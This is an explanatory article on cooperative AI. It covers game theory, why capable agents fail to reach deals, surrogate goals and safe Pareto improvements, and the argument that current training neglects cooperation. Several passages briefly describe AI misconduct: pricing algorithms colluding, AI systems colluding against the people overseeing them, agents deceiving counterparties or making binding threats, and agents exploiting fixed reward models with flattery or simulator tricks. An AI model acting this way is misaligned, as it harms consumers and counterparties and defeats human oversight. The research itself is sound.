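# Cooperative AI and the Cooperative Intelligence of Foundation Models

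## What cooperative AI studies

Cooperative AI is the field of research that studies how AI systems can bargain, keep agreements and avoid damaging conflict, with one another and with people. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) named the field and set its scope as research that helps individuals, human or machine, "to find ways to improve their joint welfare". The problems are old. They arise when drivers merge into one lane, firms fish the same waters or states prepare for a pandemic, and in each case all the parties could do better than if each looked after only itself. Software now makes some of these decisions on people's behalf.

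AI alignment, a neighbouring field, studies whether an AI system does what the person in charge of it intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem, between a person and the machine that works for them. Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems, between parties whose interests all count. For example, if a landlord and a tenant each had a perfectly aligned assistant, the two assistants would still have to agree on the rent.

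### From language models to agents

A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they train a neural network on a huge amount of text, and often images and sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model learns at this stage by predicting the next piece of text. After pre-training, it has wide knowledge but no settled way of behaving.

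A model's behaviour comes from post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they do not. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers reward the model for solving tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics or coding problems.

Developers turn a model into an agent by building software around it, known as scaffolding, that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps towards a goal. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle. They expect such uses to spread because an agent that acts and adapts without waiting for a human has a competitive advantage. As more agents come into use, they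 will interact with each other more often.

Who owns the agents matters a good deal. A company that splits a large job among a dozen agents can give them all the same goal, and can rewrite or switch off any that cause trouble. When a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, nobody has that power over both, and their goals differ by design. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, wrote in its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* of June 2026 that most present-day cases are teams under one owner, and that agents of different owners are only beginning to share the same digital infrastructure. Yet the foundation's *Research Grants 2025* states that the most important failures occur between agents with different objectives, and that work on agents with a single shared goal was much less likely to be funded. The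 interactions that researchers in this field most want to understand are therefore still the rarer ones, so much of the evidence has to come from simulations.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

The field takes its basic vocabulary from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The best-known example in game theory is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's decision. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

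| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The first player gets more by defecting in either case, and the second player faces the same payoffs. So both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

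An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of this game when the players meet once. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, such as the move from 1 each to 3 each. An outcome that leaves no room for a Pareto improvement lies on the Pareto frontier. Self-interest leads the players to mutual defection, the only outcome in the table that is not on the frontier. The two lopsided outcomes are on it because any move away from them would make the player with 5 worse off. An outcome on the frontier can therefore be unfair, and bargaining theory studies how parties settle on one point along it.

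A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. With four players, for example, each decides how much of their money to put into a common pot, and the organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four. Each coin returns only half a coin to the player who gave it, so a player always ends up with more by keeping their money. Yet if everybody gave everything, all four would finish with twice as much as if everybody kept their money.

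Repetition can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose the same two players meet again after each round with probability *p*, and each plans to cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect a total of 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + …, or 3/(1 − *p*). A player who defects immediately gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating does at least as well when *p* is at least one half. When *p* is 0.9, the expected total is 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting.

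Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain, because permanent defection by both players is still an equilibrium. And if both players know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive interaction because the players' interests partly agree (both prefer 3 each to 1 each) and partly conflict (each would like to be the lone defector). Mixed-motive games cover the broad range between games of pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps the others, and games of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Pure conflict is rare. Dafoe and colleagues cite a standard classification of games in which two players have two options each. It distinguishes 144 games based only on how each player ranks the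 four outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

Although pure conflict is rare, AI research became famous through games of pure conflict such as chess, go, StarCraft and two-player poker. Dafoe and colleagues counted citations and found that 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent work cited in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers concerned such games, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research.

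The preference has a technical cause. In a two-player game of pure conflict, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can perfect a program without knowing whom it will face. As Hammond and colleagues explain, common-interest and mixed-motive games often have many incompatible equilibria. Everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium and everyone driving on the right is another, and a driver who has learned to keep left is dangerous where others keep right. Equilibrium selection is the problem of settling on one of these equilibria.

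### The parts of cooperative intelligence

Cooperative intelligence is the set of skills that agents, people or organisations need to reach and keep mutually beneficial outcomes. Dafoe and colleagues divide it into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrate all four with self-driving cars.

Understanding means taking proper account of what others will do and of the beliefs and preferences behind their actions. A self-driving car, for instance, needs to judge whether a pedestrian walking towards the kerb while looking at a phone has noticed it. Cooperation sometimes fails only because this understanding is missing. For example, two researchers may be choosing a problem to work on together. One strongly prefers problem C. The other would accept any problem as long as they work on it together, but does not know about this preference and picks a different one. Both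 lose, even though neither was selfish. Understanding in this sense does not require conscious reasoning. A strategy that has adapted to other players' habits by trial and error also counts.

Communication requires common ground, the background both sides must share to understand a message. A police officer can wave a car through only if the car can interpret the wave. Communication is also harder when interests conflict, because each side has a reason to mislead the other. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. One can announce that he won't swerve, and the other can pretend not to have heard. A signal that is too difficult to fake, such as a good grade in a hard course, can convey information that talk alone can't.

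Commitment means binding one's future actions in a way that others can believe. A driver in heavy traffic will let in a car that wants to cross several lanes if the driver believes it will move on and not stay in front. In the prisoner's dilemma, a conditional commitment can make cooperation the better choice. If the first player is bound to cooperate when the second cooperates and to defect otherwise, the second gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. An unconditional promise doesn't work, because against a player bound to cooperate, defecting still earns 5 and cooperating only 3. Better information doesn't help either, since both players already know everything about the game. People commit themselves through contracts, through their reputations and by deliberately cutting off their own retreat. Software adds new methods, including self-executing contracts and tamper-proof hardware. All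 of these can back threats as well as promises.

Institutions are the rules and shared expectations around the players, from an unwritten convention about which side of the road to drive on to a city's congestion charge. They can change the game itself. In the table above, a fine of more than 2 for every defection would make cooperation the better choice, whatever the other player did. Such a fine is a cooperation mechanism, a rule or service that makes cooperation the better choice for agents without changing what they want. Institutions fit a little oddly in a list of skills because they are mostly part of the setting. An agent can be good at following or designing them, but researchers can also work on them without changing the agent.

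Cooperative intelligence is still loosely defined. The Cooperative AI Foundation, whose stated mission is to improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, acknowledges on its site that "further research is required to fully conceptualise and define these skills". One difficulty is that improving a component skill does not always increase cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where players who reason far enough ahead defect from the start, while those who reason less far ahead may keep cooperating. They also cite experiments in which people playing public goods games gave more when they had to decide quickly. Some of the skills are as useful for deception as for cooperation, so the foundation prefers to fund work on those that raise welfare across many settings. A model that is able to keep a bargain may still be inclined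 to break it, and the foundation's 2025 grant call gave priority to research on both capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do).

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wanted them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to coordinate among agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it by giving further training to two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. One copy learned the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows that two models can fail together even when each follows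 a sound rule, but it doesn't estimate how often this would happen on real roads, because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction that is not on the Pareto frontier. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also an overfished lake or a round of mutual defection, which can happen without any hostility. Their most everyday example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later. This is convenient for the user if nobody else has such an assistant, but if everybody has one, nobody can get a table.

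Collusion is cooperation that harms others or defeats the purpose of those who deployed the agents. Adaptive pricing algorithms spread through German petrol stations from 2017. According to investigations cited by Hammond and colleagues, their adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Software can arrive at such prices without being told to collude, because high prices turn out to be profitable. If the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are rival sellers, "cooperate" means keeping the price up, and the payoffs leave out the customers who pay it. Collusion could also undermine some AI safety proposals, which rely on one AI system to check another and assume that the two will not work together against the people overseeing them.

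These failures probably respond differently to progress in AI. Agents that share a goal and can communicate can solve most coordination problems by having one announce a plan and the rest follow it, because none has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to fade as models improve, except where agents have no time or channel to communicate. They make no such forecast for conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want and greater capability may make things worse. Alignment does not remove this tension, because agents that faithfully serve owners with diverging interests will have diverging objectives too.

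### How the field grew

Computer scientists have studied interacting programs since the 1970s, for much of that time under the name multi-agent systems. By 1997 Sarit Kraus was urging them to look beyond problems where agents share a common interest to ones where their interests partly conflict. Cooperative AI became a named field in 2020. Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, wrote their paper for the first Cooperative AI workshop, held that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They presented the field as a bet that people working on games, language, human-machine interaction and social platforms would learn more about cooperation by talking to one another, and to economists and political scientists, than by working separately.

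The Cooperative AI Foundation began work in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder, according to the foundation's 2026 job notice, *Chief Executive Officer*. By its 2025 call, it had made grants of £10,000 to £385,000, with a median close to £150,000. These sums are modest by the standards of AI research. The circle of people involved is also small, with Dafoe serving as one of the foundation's trustees and Hammond directing its research.

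The field is growing, though. The Cooperative AI Foundation received 240 applications for its 2026 doctoral fellowships, 35 per cent more than the year before, and chose 14 fellows, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. The subject matter has also shifted. The foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) lists talks on topics ranging from equilibrium selection to the law, including one on why agents built on language models sometimes fail to cooperate in social dilemmas.

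In June 2026 the foundation announced its largest call, of up to $10 million, with Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic organisation), Google DeepMind and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, known as ARIA. The call is for work on agents that belong to different owners, and it names four research areas:

- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces and workflows that span several organisations;
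- the science of agent networks, including how they become unstable and how abilities emerge in a group that no member has alone;
- the infrastructure through which agents establish identity, reputation and commitments;
- methods for monitoring and controlling whole populations of agents.

The foundation's stated reason for stepping in is that market forces will deal with some of the problems and leave others untouched.

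### The claim about foundation models

A complaint about how developers make foundation models motivates much of this activity. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that every stage of development treats the world as something that does not respond to the model. The training text is fixed, the scoring system that stands in for human judgement is frozen, and the test questions stay the same whatever the model does. A real counterparty watches the model and adjusts. This argument leads to the field's central claim about current models, which is that developers neither design nor train them for cooperation, so models that are capable and well-behaved individually may still do badly together. Researchers have taken four positions on this claim.

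Some researchers conclude that training must change. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that skill at solitary tasks does not reliably make a model good at dealing with others, so developers should train that ability directly, for instance by training a varied population of models together.

The opposing view is that capability and alignment will be enough to make models cooperative. Larger models have picked up many abilities that nobody set out to teach them, and cooperation could be another. Trivedi and colleagues also present, in order to answer it, the argument that users will abandon agents that others can't work with, so competition will make agents cooperative. If this view is right, training models specifically to cooperate is wasted effort.

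Other researchers focus more on the rules of interaction than on the agents themselves. No one can oversee how every firm trains its agents, but contracts, reputation systems and liability can give even selfish agents a reason to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* names three inspirations, including ARIA's programme on trust between agents, which is based on this idea. The programme aims to create infrastructure that lets agents enter into secure contracts without intermediaries.

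The last position is that better cooperators can do more harm. Dafoe and colleagues raised this danger in the paper that launched the field. Cooperation benefits the parties to an agreement, who may be a cartel or a criminal gang. The understanding of others that helps an agent find a deal they will accept can also help it deceive them.

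## Why capable agents can fail to reach a deal

Conflict between capable parties is hard to explain, because they could nearly always have agreed on the same result beforehand and avoided the losses from fighting. For example, a claimant might have an 80 per cent chance of winning a $100,000 lawsuit in which a trial would cost each side $10,000. The claimant can expect to gain $70,000 from a trial ($80,000 minus costs), and the defendant can expect to lose $90,000 ($80,000 plus costs). Both would prefer any settlement between those two figures to a trial. The width of that range equals the two sides' combined costs, so the range exists however strong the claim is.

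Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states fight when both would prefer some settlement to war. He accepted that some leaders are irrational and that others start wars whose costs fall on someone else, but he set those cases aside. Many familiar explanations, such as the lack of a world government, don't account for the failure to reach a settlement. Fearon found two that do: private information that a party has reason to misrepresent, and the inability to commit to a deal. He found a third, that some things cannot be divided, less convincing because states can usually make side payments, take turns or draw lots.

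Jesse Clifton applied this question to AI in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk. AI may change what parties can prove about themselves and what they can commit to doing. Later work identified incompatible ideas of fairness as another cause of failure.

### Private information and bluffing

Suppose now that the claimant's chance of winning is either 80 or 40 per cent, with equal probability, and only the claimant knows which. A claimant with a strong case can expect $70,000 from a trial, and one with a weak case can expect $30,000. If the defendant offers $70,000, the claimant will settle in either case. If the defendant offers $30,000, a claimant with a weak case will settle, but one with a strong case will go to court, where the defendant can expect to lose $90,000. The low offer therefore costs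 the defendant $60,000 on average, which is less than $70,000, so a rational defendant makes it. Half of these disputes then end in a trial, even though both sides would have done better by settling for an amount between $70,000 and $90,000.

The claimant can't solve this by announcing that the case is strong, because a claimant with a weak case would say the same. Fearon's explanation therefore needs both private information and a reason to misrepresent it, because if neither side could gain by misleading the other, they could share what they know. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the parties have unequal information about the balance of power. Even with perfectly enforceable contracts, a party's best strategy may include a calculated risk of war.

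The defendant in the example already calculates perfectly, so better reasoning would not help. Evidence that nobody can fake would help, and software might supply some. If two sides trusted the same simulator of a conflict, they could divide the stakes according to its forecast instead of fighting, but they would still have to give it honest data about their own strength.

### Inability to commit

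A deal can also fail when both sides have all the relevant information, because one of them will later have a reason to break it. Suppose two states dispute a resource worth 100 a year for four years. If they fight now, the winner gets the resource for all four years. Each state has an even chance of winning and would pay 10 to fight, so each can expect 190 from war. Sharing equally would give each 200.

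From the second year, however, one state will be much stronger, with a 90 per cent chance of winning a war over the remaining 300. It could then expect 260 from fighting and would accept no less, leaving its neighbour at most 40. Even if the neighbour took the whole 100 in the first year, it would end with no more than 140, so it does better to attack now. The rising state would be willing to promise to keep sharing equally, but nothing would force it to do so.

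Fearon concludes that preventive war results from this inability to commit, not from the shift in power itself. The historical examples in *Rationalist explanations for war* suggest that both his mechanisms operate in practice. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies them to states racing to build superintelligence and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack.

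Capable agents can fail to reach a deal even when their interests conflict only slightly. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number or 2 if they tied. When both choose 7, each gets 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 10. The other then does best by dropping to 5, and the undercutting continues until both choose 0, the game's only equilibrium, where each gets 2.

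With more quality levels, a designer can make the bonus as small as they like relative to quality, and the agents will still end up choosing the lowest level. So developers could align each agent almost perfectly with what people want and still get the worst possible service. The agents could avoid this if both could bind themselves to choose 7.

But the power to commit also creates problems. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve or crash. Each driver therefore has a reason to do it first, but if both do it at once, they will crash. Extortion also depends on commitment. Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener and gains nothing once the victim has refused, so the victim can ignore the threat unless the threatener is committed to carrying it out. Courts enforce contracts but won't normally punish a blackmailer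 for failing to carry out a threat, whereas software that could bind itself to anything could make binding threats as well as binding promises.

Transparency can make these races better or worse. An agent that can inspect its rival may see a commitment in time to avoid a clash, but transparency also gives agents a reason to commit first, because a commitment only influences a rival who can see it.

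Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe a gentler use of commitment, which they call disarmament. The parties take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has taken its step before taking the next. This works only if the sequence of steps gives neither party a reason to stop partway. Some games have no such sequence, and finding out whether a game has one can be computationally very hard.

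### Incompatible ideas of fairness

Honest agents that keep their word can still disagree about which deal is fair. Suppose that agents for two companies, Ana's and Ben's, must choose between two technical standards for a joint product. One is worth 10 to Ana and 4 to Ben, and the other is worth 6 to each. The agents can't make side payments or draw lots, and if they fail to agree, both companies get nothing.

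The Nash bargaining rule, which John Nash proposed in 1950, selects the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains. It selects (10, 4), because 10 × 4 is 40 and 6 × 6 is 36. A rule of equal division selects (6, 6). If Ana's agent insists on the Nash rule and Ben's agent insists on equal division, both companies get nothing, although each would have preferred either deal to no deal.

Other rules give reasonable people further grounds to disagree:

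| Rule | What it maximises | Score of (10, 4) | Score of (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Product of the gains | 40 | 36 |
| Utilitarian | Sum of the gains | 14 | 12 |
| Egalitarian | The smaller gain | 4 | 6 |

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares these rules and one more. None of the four has every property that economists have wanted. The Nash rule chooses the same deal whatever units each party uses to measure its gains. If Ben counted in units half the size, the deals would become (10, 8) and (6, 12). The Nash rule would still choose Ana's preferred deal, but the egalitarian rule would switch to it. However, the Nash rule can leave a party worse off when the available deals improve, which cannot happen under the egalitarian rule.

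The example depends on Ana being unable to pay Ben. If she could pay him 3, both rules would choose (7, 7). Drawing lots would not make the rules agree, because the Nash rule would then favour a three-in-four chance of Ana's preferred deal, worth (9, 4.5) on average, and the egalitarian rule would still favour (6, 6).

Stastny and colleagues tested the problem by training simple learning agents in separate pairs, then matching agents from different pairs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, these new partners cooperated. In a repeated game with two efficient outcomes, worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), agents that followed different welfare rules did much worse together. In a coin-collecting game, some agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

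Agents given a list of acceptable rules instead of a single one failed to reach a deal only when their lists had no rule in common. However, a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one plays by the stubborn one's rule, so owners have a reason to make their agents stubborn. Real negotiations are probably harder than these games, in which every agent knew exactly what the other wanted.

### Choosing among equilibria

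The dispute over standards is an example of the equilibrium selection problem, because both agents can demand (10, 4) or both can demand (6, 6), and either outcome is an equilibrium.

Measures that make cooperation possible often make this problem worse. Repeating the prisoner's dilemma allows players to cooperate, but results known as folk theorems show that it also allows a huge range of other equilibria. Roughly, if the players care enough about the future, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could hold it to. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may then pick an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, and the resulting combination of strategies may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

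Learning does not reliably solve this either. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection even though cooperative equilibria were available. A list of all the equilibria may be enough for an economist who wants to predict behaviour, but designers of AI agents need the agents to reach the same equilibrium, preferably a good one.

### Programs that read each other's code

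A program can make itself believable by showing its code, which a person cannot do. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each run by open-source AI and each with $10,000 to give away. Each fund values a dollar given to fighting climate change at 2 and a dollar given to cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If each cleans its own streets, each gets a value of 30,000. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000, because it values the other's gift too. But whatever the other does, a fund gains 10,000 by cleaning its own streets instead of giving to the climate, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma.

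Suppose each fund's owner submits a program that can read the other program before acting. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither owner would gain by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative pair, both owners submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If one owner submitted anything else, the other owner's program would defect. But this is fragile, because the programs must match exactly, and two funds with different purposes would probably run different code.

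A sturdier program cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time. The rest of the time it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one layer cooperates outright, which each layer has a 1 per cent chance of doing. Every layer above copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, a program that always defected against this one would get 5 in 1 per cent of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will.

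These results hold only if each side can be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. They are also harder to apply to language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program, so a company would have to let its rival run the model instead. Conitzer and Oesterheld also note that the theory assumes rational owners who choose the programs and doesn't explain how a learning agent would discover such a strategy.

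Even if the parties can commit perfectly, they still have to settle on one of many possible agreements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, observe that this may require them to agree on what would happen without a deal. In the game of chicken, for example, if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will see tossing a coin for the right of way as an improvement. Each driver also has a reason to say they expect the other to swerve, even if they don't.

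### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to limit the damage from threats without requiring anyone to predict who will back down. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob anticipated such threats and gave his agent an additional goal of preventing people from burning their own money. The agent treats a threat to burn $100 exactly as it would a threat to spend $100 on hostile adverts.

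Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same effort and the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed. Alice would have reason to resist a commitment never to give in, because it would take away her bargaining power, but the surrogate goal leaves her no worse off. Bob also doesn't have to estimate how likely she was to threaten him.

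For this to work, Alice has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal, and the agent has to give both threats equal weight. Alice would go back to threatening adverts if the agent took money-burning less seriously, and she could extract more from Bob than before if it took money-burning more seriously. Even with equal weights, she has no reason to switch. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less willing to yield to threats of adverts, at the risk of changing how it behaves towards a threatener who hasn't noticed the surrogate goal. Bob may still lose his market, because a surrogate goal protects him only when his agent refuses to give in.

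Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the second version of that scenario, the company threatens to burn the money the rumours would have cost. The researchers compared how often a model gave in to each kind of threat.

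Simply instructing models to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, produced the closest match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats. A three-step procedure came a close second. The model checks whether the message contains a surrogate threat, translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and responds to the translation in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The fresh conversation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less inclined to give in.

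The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. To measure them, the researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat, so the surrogate goal should make no difference. In these scenarios, the procedure changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for the fine-tuned models.

The experiments used models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and allowed only two responses, to give in or not. In a real dispute, Bob's agent could answer hostile adverts with adverts of its own, but it's unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The study tested only the target of the threat, so we don't know whether threateners would believe in a surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

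### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) builds such improvements through renegotiation, in which the players' programs work out what their default versions would have done and, if the result is wasteful, move to an outcome that is better for everyone.

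Their definition compares the results of the same default programs with and without the change, but owners might respond to the change by writing different programs. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents can now draw lots, and their owners add a rule that the agents toss a coin to choose between the two standards whenever their demands clash. The coin toss is worth (8, 5) on average, which is better for both than getting nothing. But demanding (10, 4) now gets Ana 10 instead of 8 if Ben's agent agrees, and 8 instead of 6 if it doesn't, so her agent should always demand it. Ben's best response is to let the demands clash, which gives him 5 on average. If the agents would otherwise have settled on (6, 6), the change makes him worse off.

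Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by improving the outcomes without changing the players' incentives. In their version of chicken, Ana and Ben can each dare or swerve, but Ben can also concede, which gives Ana a payoff of 8 and him nothing. Without an agreement, he would never concede, because swerving always gives him more. With one, both players first write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and the binding agreement determines what happens next.

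| What they write | Original payoffs (Ana, Ben) | New payoffs (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Ana "dare", Ben "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Ana "swerve", Ben "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If Ana writes "dare" and Ben writes "swerve", for instance, Ben concedes and Ana pays him 3 out of her 8. If both write "dare", they draw lots between crashing and both swerving, with the odds set so that each gets −2 on average. Every new payoff is half the original plus 2.5. The players therefore face the same strategic choice as before, and each should still expect the same of the other, without anyone having to say who would have backed down.

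The guarantee requires binding agreements and, in this version, payments between the players. It also assumes that players never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other player does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formalises the second assumption, which is plausible for ideal reasoners but less likely to hold for language models. In preliminary tests for the surrogate-goal study, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, until the researchers told them not to. An agent that responds to the form of a threat rather than its consequences may also treat two equivalent games differently.

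Some games have no safe Pareto improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, in a two-player game without payments, their method cannot produce one if rational play could lead to two outcomes on the Pareto frontier with different payoffs. The method therefore cannot produce one for the dispute between Ana and Ben, where both deals are on the frontier. They also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player, and found that allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common and much larger.

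Payments alone don't help in ordinary chicken, which has no option to concede, because every outcome except a crash already has the highest possible total payoff, 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outside investor. If both players write "dare", they both swerve instead and pay the investor the 24 saved by not crashing. Each is left with −9, the same as in a crash, so the incentives don't change. The players gain because the investor pays them in advance for this right. An investor who thought each player had a one-in-six chance of writing "dare" would value the right at two thirds. The scheme requires that the investor can't influence the game and that the players don't learn the price until afterwards, since knowing it might change what they expect of each other.

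When several safe Pareto improvements are available, the players still have to agree on one. In the random games, payments tended to make this choice more contentious, because they allow one player to gain at the other's expense. Players who fail to agree can still play the original game, so they are no worse off than before.

The idea may also be useful to people outside the game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who must choose which of two games others will play and has a stake in the result. If one game is a safe improvement on the other, this person can choose it without predicting how either would turn out. The designer of a marketplace for AI agents could compare possible rules this way.

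Most of this theory assumes the payoffs are known, although private information is one of the main causes of conflict. The prize-winning student project at the Cooperative AI Foundation's summer school in August 2026 was a proposal to study whether changing what agents know could produce safe Pareto improvements in bargaining. In a talk there, Oesterheld recommended further work on interventions that don't depend on predicting an equilibrium. He also recommended improving how language models reason about fair bargaining and equilibrium selection, starting with better datasets and benchmarks for testing that reasoning.

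## The case that current training leaves cooperation out

Private information, weak commitments and rival ideas of fairness can keep even ideal reasoners from cooperating. Language models may face another problem, because their developers train them in settings where nobody adjusts to what they do. Trivedi and colleagues call this approach "solipsistic", after the philosophical idea that only one's own mind is certain to exist. Their position paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, contains no new experiments. It relies on a description of how developers make models, some game theory and other researchers' findings.

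They identify three assumptions behind current methods. Exogeneity means that the model's actions don't affect the data the world produces. Stationarity means that conditions after release match those in training and testing. Singleton framing means that developers picture one system acting on the world and treat other agents as things to predict, not as parties who respond. All three assumptions are reasonable for predicting a protein's shape, because the prediction doesn't change how the protein folds, but they are much less reasonable for setting prices or negotiating a contract.

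### Fixed text, fixed rewards and fixed tests

In pre-training, the model learns from existing text. Suppose that text includes a transcript in which a buyer offers $900 for a used car and the seller accepts. If the model predicts an offer of $700, training pushes it towards $900, but the seller's next line is still an acceptance. Nothing in the transcript shows how this seller would have responded to $700. The model can still learn a lot about bargaining from the many recorded deals and quarrels, but only from the consequences of choices people made, not from those of its own.

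More records of interaction would help, but they are hard to use. Hu and colleagues point out that logs from games and simulations contain many redundant steps and irrelevant details, and the reward often comes only at the end. They suggest extracting the key decisions from these logs, or generating short episodes that each train one skill, such as negotiation or joint planning.

Post-training with human feedback adds people's judgements, but usually through a fixed model of them. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, then leave it unchanged while the language model learns to score well on it. The reward model scores the eleventh flattering answer as highly as the first, although a real user might have stopped believing the flattery by then. The checker also stays the same when developers instead reward correct solutions to mathematics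 or coding problems.

Developers now often have one language model play the user while another learns to help, persuade or negotiate. But according to *IB-RL* (2026), earlier methods for training negotiation and persuasion agents optimised a single agent against fixed data or a fixed simulator. A fixed simulator replies to each message but doesn't learn from one conversation to the next, so an agent that finds a trick that works on it can keep using that trick.

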